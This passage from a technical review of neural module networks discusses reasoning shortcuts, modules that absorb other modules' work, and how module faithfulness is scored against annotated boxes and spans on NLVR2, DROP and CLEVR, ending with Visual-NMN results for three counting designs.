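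An NMN has a version of multi-task learning built in, because many programs share the same modules. In the example of the three animals, "How many dogs are there?" served as the second task. A program also assigns each module the word it should work on, which resembles separate reading as long as the module has no access to the other words.

Marconato and colleagues measured how often three types of neuro-symbolic model learn shortcuts in practice. They collected 30 well-fitted runs of each type on the exclusive-or of three bits, with all eight combinations in the training data, and every run had learned a shortcut. No run learned one when they restricted the models to reading each bit separately. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83 to 100 per cent of the runs learned shortcuts without the restriction, and none did with it.

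Reading the digits separately was not enough to ensure that models identified them correctly when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One type of model then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. The problem also appeared on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, where a model trained only on the right actions scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but slightly lowered the action score, to 68.2.

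*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes shortcuts as symmetries in the rules. In its example, a network must match four outputs to four digits using only constraints on their sums, and swapping the digits 1 and 2 violates none of them. Different outputs still stand for different digits after the swap, so a condition that only forbids merging concepts would not detect it.

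A confident output is no evidence against a shortcut. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), models that predict each concept independently settle on one of the equivalent readings without any evidence for preferring it. In the exclusive-or example, the network may read the true pair 00 as 00 or as 11, and an output that reflected this ambiguity would give each reading a probability of one half. But with a separate probability for each bit, the closest it can get is 0.5 for both bits, which puts a quarter of the probability on each of the four pairs, including two with the wrong label. To give the right label with near certainty, the network has to put nearly all the probability on one reading. Visual-NMN also outputs a separate probability for each box, so a `find` that gives 0.95 to the black dogs and 0.05 to the white ones may be just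 as confident as one that works properly.

These results show that shortcuts are available, and the experiments show that training often leads to one, but neither shows that it always must. The counts also assume a network that can compute any function of its input, but a real network learns some functions more easily than others, and the intended function may be one of the easier ones.

### When the later modules are learned too

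In the theory so far, the reasoning layer is fixed. In Visual-NMN, `equal` and the logical operations are fixed, but `find`, `filter` and the relation modules have learned weights, so a learned module that comes after `find` can adapt to whatever `find` returns.

In the three-animal example, if `filter[black]` were a fixed and perfect test for blackness, `find[dogs]` would have to reject the black cat to keep it from being counted. It could still accept or reject the white dog. There would be two solutions instead of nine, and in one of them `find` would do both jobs. A fixed `filter` therefore rules out the swap and `filter` doing both jobs, but it doesn't force `find` to return all the dogs.

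For the exclusive-or, a learned reasoning layer may attach either label to each of the four readings. If it attaches the label 1 to k of them, each of the two true pairs with label 1 has k acceptable readings and each of the other two has 4 − k. The number of combinations of a map and a reasoning layer is

Σₖ C(4, k) · k² · (4 − k)² = 36 + 96 + 36 = 168

compared with 16 maps when the layer is fixed. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call the unwanted combinations joint reasoning shortcuts. For a task with a small range of digits, where the model predicts whether the sum of two digits is odd, they report 64 shortcuts with the fixed rule and about 100,000 joint ones with a learned rule.

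They don't count a departure from the identity as a shortcut if the network reorders or inverts its concepts and the learned layer undoes this, because nobody named the concepts in advance. Eight of the 168 combinations are acceptable by this standard. The standard is too lenient for NMNs, because a module called `find[dogs]` that returned cats would mislead anyone reading the program, even if every later module corrected for it.

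Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on a variant of CLEVR with two to four objects per image. Models had to sort images into three classes by rules such as "there is a large cube and a large cylinder". Two models that learned the rules scored 0.99 out of 1 on the classes but only 0.19 and 0.22 on the concepts. The learned rules were also faulty, scoring 0.01 when the researchers fed them the true concepts. A model given the correct rules from the start avoided this second problem but still scored only 0.25 on the concepts.

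Labels for the concepts don't guarantee that later stages use them correctly either. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data included pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one but never the reverse. On the reversed pairs, the model scored 0.01. With labels for all the digits it scored 0.40, and it reached 0.97 only with supervision on the rule as well. This suggests that even if an NMN's `find` module learns to return the right boxes, the modules after it may still use them incorrectly.

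Their theory also implies that if a task admits no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits it optimally has the intended concepts and rules, provided that spreading probability over several concepts gives its reasoning layer no advantage. Adding two digits is such a task when the network processes each digit separately, and most of the models they trained on it learned the digits.

Whether an NMN comes close to this depends on how much its shared modules constrain one another. Several features of real networks weaken those constraints by giving a module information its operation doesn't need or work that belongs to another step.

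### Words that carry the rest of the question

With contextualised representations, words that a module doesn't attend to can still affect it. Subramanian and colleagues illustrate this with `filter[red](find[car])`. Even if `find` attends only to "car", the vector for "car" may also express "red". `find` could then learn to return only red cars, which would make `filter` useless. In this form, the argument is a conjecture about what a module might learn.

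Visual-NMN's encoder processes the sentence and the boxes together, so each box's vector can also depend on the whole sentence. The `find` module only computes a weighted sum of a word vector and a box vector, but those vectors come from a large pretrained network that could already have identified which boxes contain red cars.

In the best-known example, a sentence mentions llamas eating, and `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the image. Subramanian and colleagues write that this is "presumably because it can observe the word *eating*", which would mean the module was in effect searching for eating llamas, and the image had none. They also trained a version in which they zeroed out every word that the module does not attend to, and there `find` selected the llamas correctly. The comparison suggests that context caused the error, but it covers one picture and two separately trained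 networks, and it doesn't establish that the module was looking for eating llamas in particular. Removing the context also brought `find` closer to the annotators across their annotated examples.

The clearest observation comes from question answering over text. In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the network encodes the question and the passage together, and `find[field goals]` receives the part of the encoding that belongs to the words "field goals". Its input therefore differs between "how many field goals were scored?" and "what was the shortest field goal?", even though the module's name is the same and the words are practically the same. Gupta and colleagues found that when a question asked for the longest or shortest field goal, `find` selected only that one. The program still contained `find-max-num` or `find-min-num`,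 but `find` had already made the selection.

This is the three-animals problem in a trained network, and it shows up in the answers to other questions. On a subset with only maximum, minimum and counting questions, the network scored 82.1 F1 on maximum and minimum questions and 36.2 on counting. Counting needs `find` to return every field goal, which the other questions had not trained it to do. The gap alone is weak evidence of this, because counting may simply be harder. However, counting improved a great deal when Gupta and colleagues added a training term that makes `find` return the same thing in all three kinds of question, which is good experimental support for their diagnosis. Applying the term to only maximum and counting questions helped much less, since `find` could satisfy it by returning the longest field goal for both.

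Attention over words can admit unwanted information even without contextualised vectors. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, considers "red objects left of the cube", with the program `filter[red](relate[left](find[cube]))`. In the 2017 network of Hu and colleagues, `relate` receives a weighted average of the question's words, so it might learn to return objects that are both red and left of the cube. Berlot-Attwell raises this as a possibility, not a measured result. Visual-NMN's gold attention over words prevents this, but its contextualised vectors can still admit unwanted information.

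### Later modules that read the image

A module near the end of a program can take over earlier steps if it has access to the original input. One example is `count`, which nearly every program in Visual-NMN uses. The correct answer to a counting question is a single number, which gives `find` and `filter` very little information about their mistakes. Subramanian and colleagues argue that if `count` is also a flexible network with access to the image features, it can learn to recognize and select the objects itself. The earlier modules then receive no useful training signal, because the answer no longer depends much on what they return.

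Their example, in which `count` correctly returns three from meaningless `find` probabilities, is what one would expect if this happened. They also tested the idea by replacing the flexible `count` with versions that receive only the boxes and their probabilities. Agreement with the annotators improved, and accuracy fell somewhat. This is evidence that the design of `count` affects the modules below it. But the replacements had both less access to the image and fewer weights, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences improved agreement.

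In earlier networks, only some modules had access to the image and the question. According to Berlot-Attwell, in the 2017 network `find`, `filter`, `relocate` and the modules that describe or compare objects received image features and question words, while `count`, `exist` and the modules that compare numbers received only attention maps. The last module could therefore use image features to answer a question about colour, but not to answer a counting question.

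### Wide messages between modules

A module doesn't need direct access to the image if an earlier module can pass the image on. In Johnson and colleagues' model, each module passes on 25,088 numbers, compared with 36 probabilities per image in Visual-NMN. With that many numbers, an early module could pass on nearly everything it received, and a later one could do the finding, filtering and counting together. The message format wouldn't prevent this, and the answer would still be right.

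Narrower messages, such as attention maps, can also carry more information than they seem to. In the 2017 network, `count` has a separate learned weight for each position of the attention map, so an earlier module could in principle encode the answer "three" by activating particular positions, whether or not they contain objects. A `count` that only adds up probabilities prevents this because it treats every position alike.

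The evidence that wide messages cause unfaithful modules is indirect. Berlot-Attwell describes CLOSURE, a test that combines the operations of CLEVR questions in new ways. Johnson's network did badly on it even with gold programs, so the parser wasn't the only problem. The network's modules may not work as intended in a new order. The CLOSURE paper speculates that smaller messages would help, and it introduces a network whose modules exchange single vectors. Given gold programs, that network answered all but one family of the new questions almost perfectly.

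Berlot-Attwell objects that the two networks differ in other ways. The new one shares weights between its modules, has a different internal architecture, and gives every module the image features. The last difference complicates any simple explanation, because direct access to the image can let one module do another's job. Good answers to new questions also don't measure what the modules return.

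However, Berlot-Attwell reports that the modules mostly did what they were supposed to do in a version of Johnson's network that marks objects instead of answering questions, although one had turned into a preprocessing step. All modules in this version produce outputs of the same size, so researchers could feed any intermediate output into the last module and see which objects it marked. Wide messages allow modules to exchange jobs, but nobody has isolated their effect from the other differences between these networks.

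### Programs that need a module to do more

In the cases so far, modules that performed their intended operations would have given the right answers, but so would modules that did something else. Sometimes the intended operations would give a wrong answer, and training on answers then pushes a module away from its intended operation.

Subramanian and colleagues illustrate this with `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`, a program for finding the longest touchdown. If the network has no `find-max-num` module, the program becomes `find[touchdown]`. To get the right answer, `find` then has to return only the longest touchdown, though a reader of the program would expect it to return all of them. This is not a shortcut in the sense of Marconato and colleagues, because their theory assumes that the true intermediate values lead to the correct label, and without the module they don't.

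Subramanian and colleagues trained Text-NMN without its sorting and comparison modules and show its output for one passage about an American football game. In the passage, the same player scores touchdown runs of three yards and two yards, and `find[touchdown run]` missed the two-yard run. The module may have learned to pick the longest run, or it may have failed to recognize "2-yard rushing TD" as a touchdown run. The average scores don't settle which explanation is right, because the network without these modules agreed with annotators better than the plain network but less well than one trained with labels for module outputs. The observed case of `find` returning only the longest event is the field-goal example, where the sorting module was present throughout.

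An operation that is too simple can have the same effect as a missing one. The object detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one dog. If `count` only adds up probabilities, it will count the dog more than once when `find` correctly accepts all of these boxes. The total will be right only if `find` rejects some boxes that do contain a dog, or gives them lower probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues point out the overcounting. The distortion of `find` is an inference from the arithmetic, which their experiments don't test separately.

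Gold programs can also contain a redundant step. For the NLVR2 sentence about a brown dog with its tongue out, the gold program finds the brown dog, separately finds the exposed tongue of a brown dog, and then checks that the dog has the tongue using `with-relation`. The second step already captures the whole meaning, so `with-relation` could pass its output through unchanged. Subramanian and colleagues say that such programs make learning harder because they use modules in degenerate ways, but the researchers do not measure the harm separately.

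### A module that answers by itself

`extract-answer`, the Text-NMN module that predicts the answer by itself, is the most direct way to bypass the intermediate steps. Subramanian and colleagues added it for questions that the other modules cannot express, but it also affects programs that don't use it. When the parser chooses `extract-answer`, the other modules get no training from that question, while the shared encoder learns to do the reasoning internally. The encoder can then supply `find` with vectors that already reflect the later steps.

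Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training Text-NMN with and without the `extract-answer` module. They used no gold programs in either case, so the parser was free to choose the module when it was available. Removing it brought the remaining modules' outputs closer to the annotators' and lowered the model's score on the questions. The experiment shows the module's overall effect but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, which would call for different remedies. If the other modules have had too little training, more questions with gold programs should help. If the encoder has learned to do their computation, the model could still answer those questions correctly from the wrong intermediate outputs.

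## How module outputs are scored against human annotation

Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness against annotated outputs for every step. For Visual-NMN, experts annotated 536 examples from the NLVR2 development set, drawing boxes around the correct objects for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` in the program. The Text-NMN set has 215 hand-labelled questions from the DROP development set, each with a gold program and the passage spans that each module should select.

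Both networks run gold programs during scoring, including Text-NMN, which otherwise uses its own parser. This keeps parser errors out of the module scores. For example, if the parser wrote `find[black dogs]` where the annotator expected `filter[black](find[dogs])`, the output of `find` would look wrong even though the module had executed the program correctly. However, the scores may come from programs the network would never run on its own. If Text-NMN normally answers a question with `extract-answer` alone, the scoring still runs `find` in that question's gold program and counts the result.

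### Selecting boxes in an image

The detector's boxes rarely coincide exactly with the annotator's, so the first step in scoring is to match them using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes are aligned if their IoU is above 0.5. If the boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways, they are aligned when the shift is less than a third of their width.

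A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The scores are then

precision = selected boxes aligned with an annotated box / all selected boxes

recall = annotated boxes aligned with a selected box / all annotated boxes

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator has drawn boxes around a black dog and a brown dog, and `find[dogs]` selects four of the detector's boxes.

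| Selected box | Highest IoU with an annotated dog | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole black dog | 0.80 | yes |
| Black dog without its tail | 0.60 | yes |
| Head and chest of the brown dog | 0.45 | no |
| Cat | 0.00 | no |

Two of the four selected boxes are aligned, so precision is 0.5. One of the two annotated dogs has an aligned box, so recall is also 0.5, and so is F1. The numerators differ because two boxes are aligned with the same dog. If recall used precision's numerator, it would be 2/2, as if the module had found both dogs, and with five aligned boxes on the only annotated dog in an image, it would be 5.

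If a module occurs several times in a program, Subramanian and colleagues count the boxes from all its occurrences together. They compute F1 for each example and then average the scores. The average F1 can be far below both average precision and average recall, as two further invented examples show.

| Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog, no box selected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No dog, one box selected | 0 | 1 | 0 |
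| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each 1 in the table comes from dividing zero by zero. The definitions don't cover this case, so the table follows the common convention of counting it as 1. In all other cases, precision and recall are either both zero or both positive, because any correctly selected box counts toward both. The zero-by-zero cases may explain why the weakest network has an average F1 of only 0.11 when its average precision and recall are both 0.39.

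### Four ways to average

Subramanian and colleagues also computed the scores in three other ways. The table compares their weakest network, whose `count` can read image features, with their best, which combines several remedies. The ceiling is the score a perfect module would get if it could select only from the detector's boxes.

| Scoring rule | Weakest network | Best network | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
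| Average F1 over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| One F1 from the pooled boxes of all examples | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average F1 over module occurrences | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, near misses forgiven | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Pooling gives more weight to examples with many boxes, while averaging over examples gives a picture with 30 wrong boxes no more weight than a picture with one. With pooling, the precision of the weakest network drops from 0.39 to 0.069, so only about one in 14 of the boxes it selects is right.

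The average over module occurrences counts the two photographs of an NLVR2 example separately. If only the left photograph contains dogs, a `find[dogs]` module that selects nothing in the right one presumably gets a perfect score there, whatever it selects in the left one. This probably explains why the weakest network scores so much higher with this average.

The last rule, which allows for near misses, changes only precision. Under the main rule, the box around the brown dog's head and chest lowers precision as much as the box around the cat. Under the last rule, a wrong box lowers precision only if it has practically no overlap with any annotated box. In the example with four selected boxes, precision would rise to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. The brown dog would still count as missed in recall.

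The best network leads under all four rules, with a score between 1.4 and 4.3 times that of the weakest, depending on the rule. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, Subramanian and colleagues randomly swapped the two networks' scores on individual examples 100,000 times. A difference as large as the real one appeared in fewer than one trial in a thousand, and the result was the same for the pooled scores and for module occurrences. The test accounts for chance in the choice of examples, but doesn't show whether the networks would score the same if retrained.

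Smaller differences depend on the scoring rule. On `relocate`, the weakest network scores 0.27 and the best 0.21 when scores are averaged over examples, but 0.05 and 0.11 when they are pooled. Two simpler versions of `count`, one that adds up probabilities and one that also discounts overlapping boxes, tie at 0.28 in the main scores. The first leads 0.48 to 0.43 when scored by occurrence, and the second leads 0.38 to 0.34 when near misses are forgiven. The data don't show which of the two gives more faithful modules.

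The scores also depend on the probability threshold. If `find` gives each of two dogs a probability of 0.49, it selects neither, and at 0.51 it selects both, although a `count` that adds up probabilities would return about 1 in both cases. Subramanian and colleagues mention a `filter` that gives each of 20 boxes a probability of 0.05. The scoring treats this output as empty, but the simple `count` returns 1.

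### Tongues, grass and the detector's ceiling

At the ceiling of 0.89, precision is 1 and average recall is 0.84, so the score falls short of 1 only because the detector proposed no suitable box for some annotated objects. The ceiling is 0.95 for `with-relation` but only 0.75 for `relocate`, which often has to find small things such as tongues and spots. Annotators' boxes for `relocate` cover 7 per cent of the image on average, compared with 19 per cent for `find`.

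Small boxes are hard to align because the permitted error shrinks with the box. A box around a dog 300 pixels wide can be almost 100 pixels off to the side and still pass. For a tongue 12 pixels wide, the limit is 4 pixels, and two careful annotators might differ by that much.

Water, grass and ground pose a different problem because it is unclear exactly where the box should end. If an annotator draws one box around a whole lawn and the detector proposes three boxes that each cover a third of it, `find[grass]` could select all three and still score zero. Subramanian and colleagues report low scores for such words and attribute them to the difficulty of annotation.

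The paper reports low scores for rare objects, such as 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper and 0.29 for a barbell. It doesn't give the maximum possible score for these objects, so the low scores could reflect either a module that doesn't recognize them or a detector that doesn't propose good boxes. Over the whole set, the detector explains only part of the shortfall. The best network scored 0.52 on `find`, where 0.89 was possible, and 0.21 on `relocate`, where 0.75 was possible.

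### Selecting spans in a passage

The modules of Text-NMN that select text spread a total probability of 1 over the tokens of the passage. There is nothing to align, and the score uses the probabilities directly, without a threshold. If an annotator has marked N spans and the module puts a total probability of qᵢ on the tokens of span i, the score is

I = −Σᵢ ln qᵢ

and lower is better. Suppose a passage mentions two touchdown runs, and `find[touchdown run]` puts 0.6 on the first, 0.01 on the second, and the rest elsewhere. The score is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.01 = 0.51 + 4.61, or about 5.1. Almost all of it comes from the run that the module missed. A module that put 0.3 on each run would score 2.4, although it has slightly less probability inside the spans overall.

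Subramanian and colleagues do not state the best possible score. One might expect zero, but this is true only for a single span. The following derivation is not in their paper. If the spans don't overlap, the probabilities q₁ to q_N add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/N. The geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their average, and therefore

q₁ · q₂ · … · q_N ≤ (1/N)ᴺ

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

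I ≥ N ln N

with equality when the module puts exactly 1/N on every span. The best possible score is thus 0 for one span, 1.39 for two, 5.55 for four and 23.03 for ten.

This makes the published averages hard to interpret on their own. The best Text-NMN trained with gold programs averaged 6.5, which would be close to perfect if every output had four gold spans, but would correspond to a probability of 0.0015 on the right words if there were only one. Networks can still be compared because they all answer the same questions and so have the same minimum, but comparing modules is riskier. In the Text-NMN above, `find` scored 7.6 and `relocate` 1.3. Part of that gap may come from the formula, because `find` often has to return several events and `relocate` usually returns one name or number. Subtracting N ln N from each score would remove this effect.

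The formula gives no credit for probability on words outside a gold span, even the word just before it, and treats all words inside the span alike. It also penalizes confident misses heavily. If a module puts one millionth of its probability on a gold span, that span alone adds 13.8 to the score, more than the overall average of any Text-NMN in the paper. A few such misses could account for much of an average.

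### Errors that a module inherits

Both metrics score a module's output, which depends on its input as well as its own operation. In the simplest Visual-NMN, for example, `filter` cannot select a dog that `find` missed. If `find[dogs]` misses the brown dog, `filter[brown](find[dogs])` also misses it and loses recall, even if `filter` identifies brown objects perfectly.

`filter[black]` can also get an F1 of 1 without filtering anything, if `find` has already done the filtering. The fault then shows up only in the score for `find`. Because the score for `filter` depends on the output of `find`, neither a low score nor a high one shows whether `filter` itself works.

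Giving `filter` the annotated output of `find` as its input could separate the errors `filter` makes itself from those it inherits. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for large language models in *Omanic*. Their test set has 967 four-step questions, with annotator-checked answers for every step. They asked for each step once with the correct answers to the earlier steps and once with the model's own. Averaged over models that answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, the error rate on the last step was 33.0 per cent with the model's own earlier answers and 4.7 points lower with the correct ones, so most of the errors on that step were not inherited.

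Gu and colleagues asked models about each step in a separate question. This measures whether a model can do each step, but not what it does when it answers the whole question. Even when models got all four steps right, they got only about 60 per cent of the full questions right when they had to answer directly. An NMN has an advantage because its intermediate outputs come from the same run as its answer.

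### Attention masks and decoded tensors

The program that generates CLEVR's rendered scenes records where every object is, so researchers can compute the right output for each step without annotators, and no detector limits the score. Two earlier studies took advantage of this.

Mascharka and colleagues generated 1,000 images with 10,000 questions and checked whether the centre of each attended region fell on the right object. Their first network had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.41. Leaving out the background raised precision to 0.95, so the modules seldom confused one object with another. A training penalty on unnecessary attention raised recall and precision for the whole image to 0.92 and 0.90. Accuracy on the questions fell from 98.7 to 98.5 per cent, so it did not reflect the improvement in the masks. A finer grid then brought both recall and precision close to 1.

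This check is more lenient than aligning boxes. An attended region centred on the object but three times as wide and three times as high passes, although its IoU with the object is only 1/9. The figures cover only the modules that pick out objects by a property such as colour or shape. For the modules that shift attention to one side of an object, or to other objects of the same colour, the paper shows one example each. The centre of attention would not be a sensible test for modules that shift attention to one side, since the correct output for "right of the purple cylinder" is a whole region of the image, including empty floor.

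Such figures depend heavily on the test images. In a further experiment, Mascharka and colleagues trained a network on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in four others, then tested it on scenes with the colours swapped. The probability of identifying an object's shape correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.22, while for colour it fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. In one image, the module for cubes missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. The module had learned to recognize shape partly by colour, which testing on scenes like those in the training data could not have revealed.

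In *CLEVR-Ref+*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) adapted Johnson and colleagues' network to mark objects instead of answering questions. The network receives a phrase such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", and its last module, `Segment`, turns a 128-channel tensor into a mask. They also applied the trained `Segment` module to every intermediate output and compared each mask with the objects that the step should return.

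The masks were mostly right, except after the `Unique` module, which receives a single object and should pass it on unchanged. IoU dropped by 0.66 on average after this module, and the decoded mask most resembled a mask of everything except the object, though not consistently. The mask was normal again after the next module, which always finds related or similar objects. Liu and colleagues conjecture that `Unique` had turned into a preprocessing step.

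They nevertheless call their result "direct and quantitative proof that neural modules behave in the way they are intended". This goes too far, because `Segment` extracts one mask from 51,200 numbers, and a later module may use information in them that the mask leaves out. `Unique` shows that a tensor can carry what the next module needs in a form that `Segment` doesn't decode. They also tested the network on 10,000 phrases that described nothing in the image. It marked no pixels for a little more than a quarter of the phrases and at most eight for a little more than a third, so it still marked something for most of them.

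Berlot-Attwell compares the good results of Liu and colleagues with the poor ones of Subramanian and colleagues. The comparison is weak evidence about which kind of module is more faithful, because one network worked on rendered solids and the other on photographs, the scores measure different things, and the training signals differed greatly. A network trained to mark the right objects is given their locations in every training example, whereas Visual-NMN is given only whether a sentence is true. Liu and colleagues also point out that the decoding method cannot be used for question answering, because modules such as `Count` and `Equal` discard the positions that a mask needs.

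### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Annotated intermediate steps remain uncommon, and *Explain Before You Answer* (2025), a survey of visual reasoning, finds that benchmarks rarely evaluate these steps. The newer benchmarks that do were built for general vision-language and language models, which write out their reasoning or point at parts of an image, rather than for networks with named modules.

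*Visual Reasoning Tracer* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the scoring closest to that of Visual-NMN. It has 304 questions about photographs, with annotated masks for the answer and for the objects that lead to it. Each mask from the model can match only one annotated mask, again at an IoU above 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 26.6 per cent of the intermediate objects, or 33.0 per cent when a segmentation model turned its boxes into masks. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B found only 10.2 per cent, but its answers overlapped more with the annotated ones (50.6 per cent on average, compared with 39.0 for Gemini's boxes). A model that Yuan and colleagues trained on reasoning traces of this kind found 66.3 per cent of the intermediate objects.

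These percentages are a form of recall, so a model isn't penalized for marking too many objects. They also combine two kinds of failure that gold programs distinguish for an NMN. A model may search for the right object but fail to find it, or it may reach the answer through steps that the annotators didn't consider.

Other visual benchmarks measure overlap differently or relate it to the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) has hand-drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer and scores overlap with them by intersection over area instead of IoU. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often a model's answer and its location for the object are both right or both wrong across 994 test samples. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) finds that models that locate the evidence more precisely also tend to answer better. Hiding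 the annotated objects sharply reduced accuracy, so the models needed those objects to answer. This does not show that the models used the boxes they reported. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests whether a language model uses its intermediate result by editing that result and checking whether the decision changes to match.

Programs can also supply the annotation. *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026) starts from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs that come with programs and labelled objects. Fixed rules turn the programs into 163,000 chains of steps, each with its own answer and location. This takes less work than drawing boxes by hand, but any mistake in the original labels carries over into the chains.

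The largest effort for text is *MoNaCo*, by Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025). They broke 1,315 questions down into steps, using the same method that produced the decompositions behind Visual-NMN's gold programs, and paid crowd workers to answer some 90,000 intermediate questions. Their main result, an F1 of 61.2 for the best model, covers only the final answers. The intermediate answers could be used to score the steps too, but a judge would have to decide when two differently worded answers agree. According to *V-REX* (2025), which tests models on chains of questions about images, language models are too unreliable to judge intermediate steps in a benchmark.

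## What the measurements found on image pairs and passages

Most of the evidence on how NMN modules behave outside synthetic scenes comes from experiments that Subramanian and colleagues published in July 2020. They trained six versions of Visual-NMN and five of Text-NMN, and scored each on its answers and on how well its module outputs agreed with human annotation.

For the image network, Subramanian and colleagues automatically generated gold programs for 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples of NLVR2. The programs came from *Break*, a dataset in which crowd workers split each sentence into steps and marked the words belonging to each step. The researchers describe the programs as largely correct, although the network's modules can't express some sentences, such as one about two "virtually identical" desserts. Because memory was limited, they left out training examples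 whose programs had more than 13 modules.

The baseline is LXMERT, a pretrained network that processes a sentence and an image together. Visual-NMN uses LXMERT as its encoder, so comparing the two shows roughly how much adding the modules reduces accuracy. After training on the same examples, LXMERT without modules judged 71.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

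### Three ways to count boxes

The design of `count` affects the whole network because every program uses it. Even when a sentence only claims that something exists, the network runs `count` and checks whether the result is at least one. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs.

Layer-count is the most flexible. It computes

c = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ)))

where pᵢ is the probability that the previous module gave box i, vᵢ is a vector of 768 numbers that describes the box, and FF₁ and FF₂ are small neural networks. LayerNorm rescales a vector so that its numbers have a fixed mean and spread.

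This formula is poorly suited to adding up objects. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2018) describes a similar problem in networks whose attention weights must add up to one. A single cat gets a weight of 1, while two identical cats get 0.5 each, so the weighted sum is the same vector in both cases. The probabilities in Visual-NMN don't have to add up to one, so two identical dogs give a vector twice as long as one dog. But LayerNorm removes differences in length, and if FF₂ only multiplied by a matrix, the result would again be the same for one dog and two. Layer-count would then have to get the number from the contents of the box vectors, which come from an encoder that has already processed the sentence and the image. This may be why it can return the right number when `find` has selected the wrong boxes, though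 Subramanian and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Sum-count is the version from the black-dogs example, which just adds up the probabilities:

c = Σᵢ pᵢ

If the count is too low, the training signal raises the probability of every box by the same amount per unit of error, so the earlier modules must learn which boxes should change. But Sum-count counts overlapping boxes separately, and many small probabilities can add up to a count of one object.

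Graph-count, which Subramanian and colleagues took from Zhang and colleagues, corrects for both. It uses the probabilities and the positions of the boxes, but not their visual features, and has fewer than 300 learned parameters. It starts by linking every pair of boxes, including each box with itself. The link between boxes i and j has the strength

Aᵢⱼ = pᵢ pⱼ

If k boxes have probability 1 and the rest 0, there are k² links of strength 1, so the square root of the total is k. To avoid counting an object twice, the module weakens the links between overlapping boxes:

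Ãᵢⱼ = f₁(Aᵢⱼ) · f₂(1 − IoUᵢⱼ)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are learned curves that rise from 0 to 1. Two boxes that cover the same dog now have no link to each other, but each still has its own link to every other object. The module therefore divides the weight of each box by the number of boxes that resemble it:

sᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ Simᵢⱼ

Simᵢⱼ is close to 1 if boxes i and j have the same probability and the same links, and close to 0 otherwise. The count is

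c = √( Σᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ Ãᵢⱼ + Σᵢ sᵢ f₁(pᵢ²) )

where the second sum restores each box's link with itself.

Suppose the detector proposes two identical boxes for a black dog and one for a brown dog, and `find` gives all three a probability of 1. Sum-count returns 3. Graph-count starts with nine links and removes the five that lie within a single dog, which leaves four between the dogs. The scale s is ½ for each black-dog box and 1 for the brown-dog box, so the four links contribute 4 × ½ = 2. Graph-count then restores each box's link to itself, scaled by s, which adds ½ + ½ + 1 = 2. The total is 4, and its square root is 2, the correct count.

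Small probabilities also inflate the count less in Graph-count than in Sum-count. For 20 separate boxes with a probability of 0.05 each, Sum-count returns 1. Graph-count returns about 0.07, even if its learned curves are all straight lines, because boxes with very low probabilities have such similar links that the module treats them as copies of one another.

### Scores for the image network

The table gives accuracy on NLVR2 and agreement with the annotated boxes, as average F1 over examples.

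| Network | Accuracy, % | Overall F1 | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
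| Graph-count, pretrained on boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The network with Layer-count is almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules mostly return the wrong boxes. The network had gold programs in both training and testing, so a lack of program supervision can't explain this. Replacing Layer-count with either of the simpler designs, Sum-count or Graph-count, raised overall F1 from 0.11 to 0.28, mostly because `find` improved. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points with Sum-count and by 1.6 with Graph-count.

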